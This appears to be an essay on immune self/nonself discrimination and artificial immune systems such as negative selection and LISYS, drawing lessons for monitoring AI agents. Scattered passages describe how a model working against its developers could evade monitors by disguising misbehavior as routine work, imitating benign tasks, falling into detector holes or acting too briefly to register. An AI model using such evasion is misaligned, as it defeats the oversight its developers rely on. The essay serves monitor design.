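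Each simulated receptor was a string of six characters, and it reacted to any six-character string that matched it in at least *t* adjacent positions. The starting repertoire contained all of the roughly 400 million possible strings. The researchers deleted every receptor that reacted to any of several hundred training strings from *Moby-Dick*, then tested the survivors on new strings from the same book and on strings in Xhosa, a South African language.

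With *t* = 3, the strings that set off the most receptors were mostly Xhosa, even though the model had been given only about a page of English and no Xhosa. A receptor containing a common English sequence such as "the" is likely to react to something on that page. Deleting it also prevents it from reacting to any other English text that contains the same sequence.

This only works if receptors are intermediate in breadth. With *t* = 6, each receptor matches a single string, so deleting it does not change the response to any other string. With *t* = 1, nearly every receptor reacts to both languages, and selection often deleted the whole repertoire. The two sources must also differ. The model was better at telling a language from English the less the two resembled each other, and it could not tell *Moby-Dick* from an English Bible.

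The researchers then replaced the text with the central six amino acids of real peptides. They set *t* = 4, so that each receptor reacted to about one peptide in 55,000, close to the laboratory estimate of one in 30,000. The foreign peptides came from eight pathogens, including HIV, Ebola virus and the malaria parasite. By the researchers' measure of similarity, human and pathogen peptides were harder to tell apart than modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides shared receptors with many human peptides, and none shared receptors with another HIV peptide. As a result, even a large training set of random human peptides gave the surviving receptors only a slight preference for HIV.

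Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *How different are self and nonself?*, reached a similar conclusion without simulating receptors. They built statistical models of the nine-amino-acid peptides in human and pathogen proteins, based on which amino acids occur and which tend to occur together. The human and viral distributions differed by only about 0.2 bits, so on average a viral peptide's sequence raises the odds that it is viral by a factor of just 1.15. They also used the models to classify peptides, with ten self peptides for every foreign one. Even with a threshold so high that it caught only one foreign peptide in a thousand, about half the alarms were false.

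The immune system can still tell self from foreign because self is a finite list. Of the nearly 10¹² possible peptides of this length, only about 10 million occur in human proteins, so a receptor can recognize peptides in the gaps between them. No general rule describes the list, so the immune system can only memorize it. In most machine learning, fitting the training examples this closely would be overfitting, which makes a system fail on new data.

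The gaps are also narrow. More than 1% of viral peptides are a single amino acid away from a human one, 10 to 100 times as many as would be expected if sequences were random. Mayer and colleagues conclude that T cells should concentrate on peptides very close to self, since most foreign peptides are there. Data on known immune responses agree with this, as foreign peptides one or two substitutions away from self were more likely to provoke a response than those three or more away. If misbehavior is similarly close to normal work, detectors for bizarre behavior would find little, and the useful ones would respond to slight departures from routine.

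Misbehavior may not be that close to normal work. Benign and harmful activations might differ as much as English and Xhosa do, so detectors tested on a modest sample of benign tasks could generalize. Developers would have to measure this for each model and each kind of misbehavior. Mora and Walczak point out that if a rule for recognizing self existed, pathogens would be under strong pressure to evolve peptides that fit it. A model working against its developers might have a similar reason to make its misbehavior look routine.

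### Choosing the sample

Wortel and colleagues found that choosing better training peptides helps even when self and foreign are very similar. Many self peptides are near-duplicates to receptors, so testing against one deletes most of the receptors that react to the others. A random sample includes many of these redundant peptides and misses isolated ones that no other peptide can replace. When the researchers used an optimization method to choose peptides that would delete as many different self-reactive receptors as possible, the surviving receptors showed a much clearer bias toward HIV peptides. Favoring peptides with rare amino acids also worked for all eight pathogens.

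Favoring unusual self peptides in training worked even when the "foreign" peptides were a random set of human peptides that the researchers had kept out of training. No rule could separate these from the rest, so the improvement must come from better coverage. The training set includes the unusual self peptides, and the remaining self peptides mostly resemble something in it, whereas the withheld set still has unusual peptides of its own. This suggests that developers choosing benign tasks to test detectors should give rare kinds of work more than their natural share. Nobody has yet shown that the thymus selects peptides this way, and Wortel and colleagues say that current techniques don't permit the ideal experiment.

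### The second signal

Since many self-reactive T cells leave the thymus, other mechanisms must restrain them. The best known is that a T cell needs two signals to become fully active. The first comes from its receptor binding its peptide. The second, called costimulation, comes from other molecules on the antigen-presenting cell, which displays more of them during an infection. A T cell that receives both signals multiplies and attacks. One that receives only the first tends to become anergic, meaning it survives but is less able to multiply.

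A cell that recognizes a self peptide in healthy tissue normally gets the first signal without the second. In effect, a match in healthy tissue counts as evidence that the match is harmless. B cells depend on a similar check. *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* notes that the body contains B cells specific for many self antigens, but they stay silent unless they get help from T cells that respond to a linked antigen.

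Yu and colleagues observed anergy directly. They exposed equal numbers of self-specific and foreign-specific CD8 cells from each of five donors to the peptides they recognize and an antibody that supplies the second signal. Over the following days, the foreign-specific cells multiplied and the self-specific cells declined in number. Because the second signal was present, the self-specific cells' unresponsiveness was a lasting state, whether they acquired it in the thymus or later. A stronger artificial stimulus could still make them multiply.

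This reversibility is useful if a pathogen resembles self, but it also makes the rule less safe than deletion. An infection supplies the second signal to any nearby T cells, including those that recognize self peptides on the same antigen-presenting cells. Yu and colleagues note many examples of autoimmunity following an infection. They also studied type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Five people with the disease had 2.7 times as many T cells that recognize an insulin-related peptide as five healthy people of similar ages. The healthy people had these T cells too, so the disease must also involve a failure of restraint.

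### Regulatory T cells

Regulatory T cells suppress other T cells. They make up about 5% to 10% of CD4 cells and, on average, react more strongly to self than other T cells do. Shimon Sakaguchi identified them in 1995. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell later found that defects in the gene FOXP3 cause severe autoimmune disease in mice and humans. Further work showed that regulatory T cells need this gene to develop. The three shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

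A regulatory T cell also responds to a peptide, but it does so by suppressing other T cells nearby. One way is to consume interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signaling molecule that activated T cells release and need to multiply. According to MIT's lecture notes *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)*, regulatory T cells consume IL-2 without producing any, which can deprive a self-reactive cell of it even after that cell has become active. *CD4 regulatory T cells require CTLA 4 for the ...* suggests, based on patterns of gene expression, that regulatory T cells may also weaken the stimulation that antigen-presenting cells provide.

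Regulatory T cells react preferentially to self, so a self peptide attracts more suppression than a foreign one. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations by Regulatory T Cell Suppression* presents a model in which this difference is enough to distinguish self from foreign peptides, even when ordinary T cells bind both with overlapping strengths. *Peripheral tolerance by Treg via constraining OX40 signal in autoreactive T cells* describes a mouse experiment that isolated the effect by using a thymus that lacked one self antigen. T cells reactive to that antigen escaped, began to multiply in the lymph nodes and then disappeared, and their disappearance depended on regulatory T cells.

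Regulatory cells can fail to restrain an escaped cell if none of them matches its antigen. Legoux and colleagues found extra regulatory cells specific for the lung and intestinal antigens they studied, and the body tolerated those antigens but not the pancreatic one. In *Altered selection on a single self ligand promotes ...*, regulatory T cells with other specificities could not compensate for lost tolerance to a single self peptide. So the regulatory cells need a varied repertoire too. Mora and Walczak describe a theoretical model in which preventing autoimmunity requires a minimum number of distinct regulatory receptors.

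Even matching regulatory cells can be overwhelmed. In Legoux and colleagues' experiments, repeated exposure to the antigen broke the tolerance these cells provided, but not tolerance based on deletion. Mora and Walczak also question whether such a small fraction of T cells can suppress so many others. A monitoring system could copy this mechanism with detectors that recognize particular kinds of benign work and count against an alarm. These detectors would reduce false alarms only for the kinds of work they covered, and a misbehaving model could imitate that work to avoid an alarm.

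### Requiring a quorum

Butler and colleagues proposed a theory of tolerance in which an immune response starts only when enough T cells respond to the same peptide, so a few self-reactive cells do no harm. Mora and Walczak report that Butler's group estimated the best threshold at about 40 cells, with 10 to 30 cells responding to a self peptide and 50 to 100 to a foreign one.

Altan-Bonnet and colleagues give a simple version of the mathematics. As before, let *R* be the number of receptors and *p* the probability that one recognizes a given peptide. Let *x* be the share of self peptides that each T cell meets in the thymus, and assume that this is a random sample, different for each cell. A foreign peptide then activates *Rp* cells on average. A self peptide activates *Rp*(1 − *x*), because deletion has removed a fraction *x* of the cells that would have responded. Both counts vary by chance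 with a standard deviation of about √(*Rp*). The gap between the averages is *Rpx*, so it is large compared with the random variation when

*Rpx*² is much greater than 1

and the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at *Rp*(1 − *x*/2).

Altan-Bonnet and colleagues apply this to a billion receptors that each recognize one peptide in 100,000, with *x* at 1%. On average, a foreign peptide activates 10,000 cells and a self peptide 9,900, with a standard deviation of 100. A threshold halfway between the two would misclassify about 31% of foreign peptides and 31% of self peptides. If *x* were 5%, the gap would be 500 cells and each error rate about 0.6%. Deletion that is almost useless for judging one cell can therefore support a reliable group decision if the group is large and the cells' errors are independent.

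However, the simple version doesn't fit well with the threshold of 40. If a foreign peptide activates only 75 cells and deletion has removed 10% of those that react to self, the gap is about 8 cells, which is less than the random variation. Butler and colleagues' numbers imply that roughly a quarter as many cells respond to self peptides as to foreign ones. The threefold difference between men and women for the Y chromosome peptide is close to this, but Yu and colleagues found no comparable shortage of cells for the other self peptides.

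The independence assumption is another weakness. If the thymus never displays a particular self peptide, no T cell is tested against it. The cells that recognize that peptide are then as plentiful as they would be without deletion, so counting more of them doesn't help. This may explain why Legoux and colleagues found no deletion for some tissue antigens.

T cells appear able to respond to their own numbers. In an experiment reviewed by Altan-Bonnet and colleagues, Polonsky and colleagues placed different numbers of T cells in tiny wells and filmed them. The rate at which the cells began turning into memory cells depended on how many were in the well at that moment, and was higher above about 30. Blocking IL-2 lowered the maximum rate, and blocking another signaling molecule, IL-6, raised the number of cells needed for the higher rate. But all the cells had the same receptor, and the experiment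 measured whether they became memory cells, not whether they attacked, so it supports the counting mechanism more than the theory that counting separates self from foreign. The number 30 would presumably change with the size of the well, because the signals spread by diffusion.

Mora and Walczak also object that the number of T cells that match a peptide before selection varies by a factor of 10 to 100 from one peptide to another. If 200 cells recognize a self peptide and deletion removes half, the remaining 100 are indistinguishable from the response to a foreign peptide that 100 cells recognized from the start. A threshold of 40 cells would permit an attack in both cases and would miss a foreign peptide that only 30 cells recognize. AI monitors would have the same problem if some kinds of benign work set off many more detectors than others, and a single quorum for all tasks would then be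 a poor choice.

### Responding to quantity and to change

An individual T cell can also use the amount of an antigen to distinguish foreign from self. Lipsmeier and Baake (2009), in *Rare event simulation for T-cell activation*, modeled a T cell that adds up the signals from every peptide on an antigen-presenting cell and responds if the total passes a threshold. In their example, the presenting cell displays 100,000 peptide molecules of 1,550 self types, in 50 or 500 copies each. With so many types, the total usually stays near its average. A foreign peptide present in many copies adds the same signal many times, so for the few T cells that bind it well, the total rises far above normal. T cells in the model can therefore tell self from foreign without any assumed chemical difference between the two. They fail to do so when the foreign peptide is scarce, and a self peptide that becomes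 unusually abundant can trigger a false alarm.

In other theories, the response depends on how the stimulus changes. In dynamic tuning, a stimulus activates T cells quickly and suppressive mechanisms more slowly. A sudden increase triggers a response before suppression builds up, but a constant stimulus soon has no effect, however strong it is. Such a system can respond to proportional changes, so that a rise from 10 units to 20 has the same effect as one from 100 to 200. This would explain how the body tolerates self antigens at very different concentrations without a separate threshold for each. Discontinuity theory, which Thomas Pradeu and colleagues proposed in 2013, extends the idea to immunity in general and holds that the immune system responds to how fast its stimuli change.

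A system that responds only to change can miss a threat that grows slowly enough to become part of the background, and it can react to harmless changes that are abrupt. An AI monitor that compared an agent only with its own recent behavior would have both problems, and it would never flag an agent that had misbehaved steadily from the start. The immune system must do more than detect change, because it responds to some constant stimuli. Mora and Walczak give the example of cytomegalovirus, a common virus that persists for life, usually without symptoms. The stimulus is stable, yet the T cells that respond to it make up a large and growing share of the repertoire. Mora and Walczak suggest that the response might have adapted to a high but suppressed level, though nobody has checked whether this explanation works quantitatively.

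### The danger model

Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994 that the immune system responds to damage rather than to foreignness as such. In this danger model, injured or stressed cells release alarm signals, such as molecules that healthy cells keep inside them. These signals cause antigen-presenting cells to provide costimulation, so the model is largely a theory of what triggers this second signal. An earlier theory by Charles Janeway held that the cells provide it when they recognize molecular patterns shared by many microbes. The danger model would explain why the body tolerates food and harmless gut bacteria, which are foreign but normally do no damage. It also inspired a family of computer security algorithms.

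Critics of the danger model argue from transplants that foreignness matters even when the damage is the same. Surgery damages tissue whether a skin graft comes from the patient or from someone else, but without treatment, the body rejects only the other person's skin. A defender can reply that damage only permits a response, and that the patient has no active T cells against their own skin. But if deletion leaves as many self-reactive cells as Yu and colleagues found, anergy or regulatory T cells must restrain them after every injury, and damage alone can't explain why most wounds heal without autoimmune disease. Critics also object that "danger" is hard to define without referring to the immune response it is supposed to explain.

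The idea is attractive for monitoring because it treats evidence of harm separately from evidence of novelty. In the build-cache example, the deletion looked routine, but another team losing a file it was using would count as damage. Such a damage signal arrives only after some harm has happened, and it would miss misbehavior that leaves no visible damage, such as quietly copying data.

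## The negative selection algorithm, step by step

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) turned negative selection into an algorithm that detects changes to computer files, such as those a virus makes. Most virus scanners of the time looked for patterns from known viruses, but this algorithm needs only a clean copy of the file. It treats that copy as self and everything else as foreign. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls the paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Perelson and De Boer had just worked out how broad a receptor should be, and their mathematics applies to the algorithm almost unchanged.

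### Making the detectors

The algorithm works like this:

1. Cut the protected data into strings of equal length. These strings are self.
2. Generate a random string of the same length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare the candidate with every self string. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, regularly compare the detectors with the data. No detector matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

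If a match required two strings to be identical, each detector would cover only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings. The algorithm therefore uses a looser rule called *r*-contiguous matching. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. The rule comes from Percus and colleagues' work on receptor binding, and Wortel and colleagues later used it for their simulated receptors.

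In the paper's small example, *r* is 2 and the algorithm cuts the data, 1011011100110000, into 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The first candidate, 1000, has the same last three bits as 0000, so the algorithm discards it. It also discards the second, 1100, which has the same last two bits as 0000. The third, 1101, agrees with 1011 in the first and last positions and with 0111 in the second and fourth, but these positions aren't adjacent. It agrees with 0011 and 0000 in only one position each, so it matches none of the four strings and becomes a detector.

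Suppose a virus now changes 0011 to 0101. The detector and the new string agree in their last three bits, so the algorithm reports a change. If the virus changes 0011 to 1000 instead, the detector and the new string agree only in their first and third bits, and the algorithm misses the change.

More detectors wouldn't help, because 1101 is the only one of the 16 possible four-bit strings that matches nothing in self. It matches 8 of the 12 foreign strings, so the algorithm can never detect the other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010).

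The algorithm also can't detect deletions, since removing a string leaves nothing new for a detector to match. A monitor like this would have trouble catching omissions, such as the missing report from the agent that deleted another team's file.

### How many detectors it takes

As before, let *p* be the probability that a detector matches a random string. For binary strings of length *l*, it is approximately

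*p* = ((*l* − *r*)/2 + 1) / 2ʳ

With two random 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, a run of eight or more matching bits starts at the first position with probability 1/256. It starts at each of the next 24 positions with probability 1/512, because the bit before it must differ. These probabilities add up to 0.0508, which is slightly above the exact match probability of 0.0502 because the sum counts some pairs of strings more than once.

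The rest of the calculation is the same as for the thymus, with strings instead of peptides. All *R* detectors miss a random foreign string with probability *E* = (1 − *p*)ᴿ, so 46 detectors should miss 9.4% of changes. With *N* self strings, the number of candidates the algorithm has to generate is

*M* = ln(1/*E*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ)

For 128 self strings, about one candidate in 730 survives, so finding 46 detectors should take around 33,600 candidates.

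Forrest and colleagues checked these predictions on random data. For each number of self strings, they made 46 detectors, replaced one self string with a random one, and looked for a match. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| Self strings | Candidates generated | Changes missed (predicted: 9.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 8.5% |
| 32 | 240 | 9.9% |
| 64 | 1,253 | 12.4% |
| 96 | 6,618 | 13.0% |
| 128 | 34,915 | 15.7% |

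The prediction for the number of candidates was accurate, but that number doubles with every 13 or 14 additional self strings because the detectors are too broad. The best *p* is near 1/*N*, as for receptors in the thymus, so a *p* of 0.05 suits about 20 self strings. With *r* = 11, the same formulas give 410 detectors from only about 840 candidates. Making the detectors then takes less computation, but running them takes more, because the computer has nine times as many to compare with the data.

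The miss rate rose well above the prediction. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, explain that as self grows, fewer valid detectors are available and they become more alike. Their coverage overlaps, so 46 of them cover less than 46 independent detectors would.

The formula for *E* doesn't contain *N*, and the 1994 paper concludes from this that 46 detectors can protect a data set of any size. That can't be right. If a set of detectors matched every foreign string and no self string, someone could use it to reconstruct self, so the set must hold as much information as self does. D'haeseleer and colleagues extended this argument to detectors that miss a fraction *E* of foreign strings. For binary strings, the minimum is

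*R* = *N* × log₂(1/*E*) / *l*

By this bound, 46 detectors with a 10% miss rate can protect at most about 440 random self strings. The bound applies to any method that never flags self, whatever its matching rule. It is lower for data with regular structure, which contains less information.

D'haeseleer and colleagues also describe two ways to generate fewer useless candidates. One algorithm counts the valid detectors without listing them and then picks from them at random, in time proportional to the size of self. Another chooses each detector to overlap as little as possible with those already chosen, and needed 8% to 41% fewer detectors than the formula for independent detectors predicts. Both work only for *r*-contiguous matching, and their memory use grows exponentially with *r*.

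### Tests on programs and viruses

Real files were much easier to protect than random ones. Forrest and colleagues infected more.com, a small program supplied with the DOS operating system, with the TIMID virus, which alters the first five bytes of a file and adds 300 bytes to the end. The file contained 655 self strings of 32 bits. With *r* = 9, two detectors caught the infection in 73% of trials, and ten caught it in all 100 trials.

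There are two reasons for this. First, strings in a real program resemble one another, so they rule out many of the same candidates. Finding ten detectors took 7,274 candidates, but would have taken about 100 million if the 655 strings had been random. Second, the virus changed about 76 strings, and detecting any one of them was enough. Those strings were probably similar to each other or to self, however, because two detectors missed the infection 27% of the time, and should have missed it only about 2% of the time if the 76 strings had been independent and random.

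Small changes were harder to catch. In a second set of tests, the researchers compiled a C program and represented each instruction as one of 104 symbols. Inserting a short loop shifted everything after it, and two detectors caught this 74% of the time. When they changed a single symbol, 50 detectors caught it 38% of the time and 100 caught it 76%.

None of this shows that the algorithm is a good way to protect files. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, reveals almost any change with far less computation. D'haeseleer and colleagues acknowledge that people often raised this objection, and reply that negative selection can show where a change occurred, run in separate pieces on separate machines, and tolerate small deviations. These advantages matter more for data that changes legitimately, because a checksum would raise an alarm at every change.

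### Holes

D'haeseleer and colleagues call a foreign string a hole if every detector that matches it also matches self. In the small example, 1000 is a hole. A detector matches 1000 only if it has the same first two, middle two or last two bits. The self string 1011 has the same first two bits as 1000, and the self string 0000 has the same middle two and last two. The algorithm therefore discards every candidate that could detect 1000.

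Longer strings have holes for the same reason. Suppose *r* is 7 and self contains these two 16-bit strings, which have the same six bits in the middle:

- 0000 010101 000000
- 1111 010101 111111

Joining the start of the first self string to the end of the second gives 0000 010101 111111, which is foreign. But any seven adjacent bits of it come from one of the two self strings, because a stretch that included bits from both ends would be at least eight bits long, so no valid detector can match it. A foreign string made from pieces of self is undetectable if the pieces overlap enough.

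Broader detectors leave far more holes. With 250 random self strings of 32 bits, D'haeseleer and colleagues counted 2,649 holes at *r* = 11, which is less than one string in a million. At *r* = 8, where the detectors are broader, there were 518 million, or 12% of all strings, so no number of detectors could have brought the miss rate down to 10%. They also proved that holes can occur under any practical matching rule in which every detector matches the same number of strings.

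Holes can be useful. Wortel and colleagues selected receptors against a page of English, and the receptors mostly did not react to new English text because of complete or partial holes. D'haeseleer and colleagues similarly note that small departures from a program's known behavior are usually harmless, so an alarm would be unwelcome. But they add that viral code consists of the same kinds of instructions as legitimate code, so it is more likely than random data to fall into a hole. Holes would therefore help a monitor avoid false alarms on unfamiliar benign work but also make it miss misbehavior that looks routine, and reducing one effect would tend to reduce the other.

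### Different detectors at each site

Forrest and colleagues thought the main advantage of their algorithm was that each computer can have its own random detectors. If one site misses a change with probability *E*, then *k* sites should all miss it with probability *E*ᵏ. In the single-symbol test, 100 detectors missed the change 24% of the time, so five sites with 100 detectors each would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

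Each site can also have very few detectors. With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, a hundred sites with one detector each would together catch 99.4% of random changes, and each site would need to generate only about 730 candidates. (The 1994 paper gives 269 candidates and at least 98%, but these figures don't follow from its formulas.) One site with 100 detectors would catch the same share, but spreading them out divides the work, and an attacker who learns to evade one site's detectors still has to evade the others. However, the calculation counts a change as detected if any site raises an alarm, and the sites that missed it may already be infected.

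The formula *E*ᵏ also assumes that all changes are equally hard to detect. Suppose each site misses 10% of changes. If every change has a 10% chance of being missed by each site, ten sites will together miss one in 10 billion. If instead the same 10% of changes are holes at every site and the sites catch all the rest, ten sites will still miss 10%. D'haeseleer and colleagues point out that sites protecting the same data with the same matching rule have the same holes, even if they choose their detectors independently.

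Their solution is to vary the matching rule as well. For example, each site can shuffle the bits of every string into its own fixed order before comparing it with the detectors. This changes which bits are adjacent, so a string that is a hole at one site may be detectable at another. Similarly, individual animals have different MHC molecules, so they display different peptides from the same germ. *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (Hofmeyr, 1999) showed that shuffling can't eliminate every hole, but it does increase the number of self strings needed to create one. For AI monitors, this suggests that giving detectors different representations of a model's activations would be more useful than training many detectors on the same one.

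### Sequences of system calls

Files are easy to treat as self because they rarely change. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues looked for something equally stable in the behavior of running programs. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. A program can make these calls in a huge number of orders, but over short stretches the order was very consistent.

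Their method slides a window along a record of normal behavior and stores in a database which system calls follow which, and at what distance. In one of their examples, the normal sequence is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close, and each call is paired with the next three. If a later run has open in place of the second mmap, 4 of its 18 pairs are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

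The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent it 112 artificial messages, chosen to make it behave in as many normal ways as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database had only about 1,500 entries. Other programs were easy to distinguish from sendmail, with mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32%.

Attacks stood out much less. At the same window size, two kinds of successful attack on sendmail had mismatch rates between 1.5% and 4.2%, and a third had only 0.3%. A forwarding loop, an error in which two accounts keep sending the same message to each other, had a rate of 1.8%, so no single cutoff could have flagged all the attacks and ignored the loop.

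These rates are averages over a whole run, so a brief attack in a long run has little effect on them. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) instead counts mismatches within the last 20 calls, which shows where they cluster. Averaging a monitor's scores over a million-token agent transcript would dilute brief misbehavior in the same way as averaging over a whole run.

The 1996 paper didn't set an alarm threshold or measure a false alarm rate. The researchers had added every normal mismatch to the database as it arose, so no normal mismatches remained. In the later article, the database for a printing program in everyday use grew from 171 sequences after one month to 354 after four, mostly because of network errors. Each new sequence could have caused a false alarm. The method would also miss attacks that involve only normal calls, such as an intruder using someone else's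 account.

This system borrowed the idea of self from immunology but did not use negative selection. It stored normal patterns and flagged everything else. Forrest and colleagues argue that detectors for foreign patterns are easier to distribute across sites. A site that stores only half of the normal patterns will raise false alarms over the other half unless it consults the other sites. With half of the detectors, it will miss some attacks, but its alarms will be as reliable as with the full set.

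### A network system with a changing set of detectors

Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000) describes LISYS, which combines negative selection with behavior monitoring to detect intrusions into a computer network. In LISYS, self is the set of connections that normally occur between computers. LISYS represents each connection as a 49-bit string that records which computer opened it, which one received it and what service it used, such as email.

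The researchers recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. They removed traffic to web and file servers because unfamiliar computers contact those servers all the time, which leaves the traffic with no stable normal pattern. This left 1.5 million connections, of which only 3,900 were distinct. Each of the 50 computers had 100 detectors, with *r* = 12, and could monitor all the traffic on the network.

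Each new detector is generated at random and spends its first four days immature. If it matches any connection during this tolerization period, the system replaces it. Detectors are filtered against live traffic, so nobody has to compile a list of normal connections. In simulations, shortening the period to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day. The scheme depends on attacks being rare, because an attack that continues throughout the four days will eliminate the immature detectors that match it.

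A detector that survives raises an alarm only after about ten matches. Its match count falls by one a day on average, so the matches must come close together. This activation threshold reduced false alarms almost in proportion to its size. Each computer temporarily lowers its threshold when several of its detectors get their first match at around the same time, which helps detect attacks that come from many places at once.

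The alarm goes to a human operator, who has a day to confirm it. This confirmation plays the role of the second signal that T cells need. If the operator doesn't reply, LISYS treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Immunity by Design* gives two reasons for treating no reply as a false alarm. False alarms are more common than real ones, so this saves the operator work. And if people could delete detectors by sending a message, an attacker might send one too.

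Mature detectors last 14 days on average before the system replaces them, so any gaps in coverage keep moving and an attacker can't rely on them. This turnover also means that about 23% of detectors are immature at any time and can't raise an alarm.

When the operator confirms an alarm, the detector with the closest match among those that raised it becomes a memory detector. Unlike other detectors, it has no fixed lifespan and needs only one match to raise an alarm. In one simulation, LISYS detected 25% of a set of 1,000 unfamiliar connections the first time and 75% when they returned 20 days later. The improvement depended on turnover as well as memory, because new detectors could match connections the earlier ones had missed.

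### How well the network system worked

Hofmeyr tested the detectors on real traffic by training them on the first 43 days and counting false alarms in the last seven. Those seven days contained 137 normal connections that had not appeared before, and each occurred about four times, so a system that flagged every occurrence would have raised 78 false alarms a day. The table shows how much the threshold and human confirmation reduced that rate.

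| Matches needed for an alarm | False alarms a day, no confirmation | Operator has one day | Operator has a few minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Confirmation removes a faulty detector before it can repeat its mistake, so a shorter delay is better. Confirmation can't prevent each detector's first false alarm.

The attacks were seven real incidents from the same network, mostly attempts to find computers with known weaknesses. When a single match was enough for an alarm, the detectors caught every foreign connection in all seven. With a threshold of ten, they still caught all seven incidents and, on average, 81% of the foreign connections. The higher threshold cut false alarms by about nine tenths while reducing detection modestly.

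Giving each computer a different representation also helped. *Immunity by Design* reports a test with an eighth, artificial incident of 200 random connections between computers inside the network. LISYS detected all eight incidents with shuffled bits and seven without. But different representations didn't make the detectors fully independent. When Hofmeyr added more detectors to each computer, detection of random internal connections improved less than the formula predicted. The connections that remained undetected were probably very close to self, and few of the additional detectors could match them.

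With the complete life cycle, LISYS caught all seven real incidents in simulation and raised 1.76 false alarms a day. It detected at least 44% of the foreign connections in each incident. The simulated network had 25,000 connections a day, so the false positive rate was about 0.007%. At that rate, the 50 days in which the seven incidents occurred would have produced about 88 false alarms, or 12 to 13 per incident. An operator could easily handle two false alarms a day, but a network with a thousand times as much traffic and the same error rate would produce about 1,760 a day.

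The simulated rate is also optimistic. The simulation drew its normal traffic from the 3,900 connections already on record, so it never produced a new one. Hofmeyr estimated that it would take about 300 days of real use for every normal connection to occur at least once, even if normal behavior didn't change. The 4.3 false alarms a day from the test on real traffic are probably a better guide, although that test didn't include the full life cycle. Both figures assume that the operator never confirms a false alarm as real.

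The detection results depend on the kind of attack. The incidents consisted largely of scans, which make many unusual connections in quick succession, so a threshold of ten matches did little to hinder detection. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge that an attacker could evade LISYS by making only a few connections or by spacing them out. An AI agent can do serious harm with one command, and a monitor that waited for ten matches would probably not raise an alarm in time.

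## What went wrong with artificial immune systems and what replaced them

LISYS recorded only which computers were connected and for what service, so an attack over an ordinary connection would look normal. For example, an intruder might break into a machine from a remote computer that often contacts it. Kim and Bentley raised this objection in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001) and tested negative selection with a fuller description of network traffic.

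### Too many detectors for real traffic

They described each connection by 33 properties, such as its duration, its number of packets and any errors in opening it. They divided each property's values into ten groups, so a connection became a string of 33 digits, and they used *r*-contiguous matching. The data covered only 15 to 20 minutes of traffic. From this they took one category of normal traffic, 192 connections to outside mail servers, and used 154 to select the detectors and 38 to test them.

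With *r* = 4, the usual formulas, adapted to strings of digits, predicted that 535 detectors would catch 80% of random foreign strings and that finding them would require testing only 955 candidates. Yet a full day of computing did not produce one valid detector. A likely reason is that the formulas assume a random detector agrees with a connection on each property one time in ten. But some properties of real traffic, such as error counts, are nearly always zero. If several of the ten groups for a property include zero, accidental matches become much more common.

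With *r* = 9, more than a third of candidates survived, but each detector took 72 seconds to make, so 1,000 took 20 hours. These 1,000 detected 14% to 16% of the connections in four sets of simulated attacks. Kim and Bentley calculated that reaching 80% would require 643,775,165 detectors and 1,429 years on the same computer. Their formula gives about 71 million detectors, which would take roughly 160 years, still far too long to be practical.

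The detectors also flagged 12.6% of the normal test connections, which was nearly as high as the percentage of attacks they flagged. A faster computer would not have fixed this problem. Increasing the number of detectors from 100 to 1,000 raised the detection rates by four or five percentage points and the false positive rate by about the same amount. The additional detectors were therefore about as likely to match new normal traffic as an attack. The false positive rate is imprecise because it comes from only 38 test connections, but nothing in these results suggests that 71 million detectors would have distinguished attacks from normal traffic.

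Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should filter out harmful detectors, and that a different process has to produce good ones. They proposed one modeled on clonal selection, in which useful detectors multiply and mutate. An AI developer could similarly train detectors on informative data and use benign tasks only to reject the ones that raise false alarms.

### The comparison with other one-class methods

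*On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2006) began as an attempt to build an intrusion detection system with negative selection and ended by rejecting the method. One of its arguments is that generating detectors can take too much computation. If 254 computers connect to 254 servers on 500 ports, there are over 32 million distinct normal connections, and finding a single valid detector with LISYS's settings would take about 10⁶⁶⁷⁸¹ candidates. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that every computer contacts every server on every port and that the resulting strings are random. The real network had 3,900 distinct connections in 50 days.

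Stibor also questioned the shuffled representations that LISYS used to reduce holes. One set of tests used 1,000 points in a plane as normal data, encoded as 16-bit strings. Without shuffling, and with *r* between 8 and 10, the holes lay in and around the clusters of normal points, where they prevent false alarms. Shuffling the bits scattered the holes at random and sometimes made them more numerous. A hole far from normal data hides attacks without preventing any false alarms. Hofmeyr and Forrest caught one more incident with shuffling than without, so varied representations can help. But each representation should keep normal cases similar to each other.

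The main comparison used data made up of numbers. In this setting a detector is a sphere, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and anything inside it counts as abnormal. Stibor tested V-Detector, an algorithm by Ji and Dasgupta that picks a random point and expands a sphere around it until the sphere almost touches the nearest normal example. It adds spheres until random test points suggest that they cover enough of the space. The alternatives were one-class methods, which also learn only from normal examples but describe the normal region directly:

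- Positive selection puts a small sphere around every normal example and flags whatever falls outside all of them.
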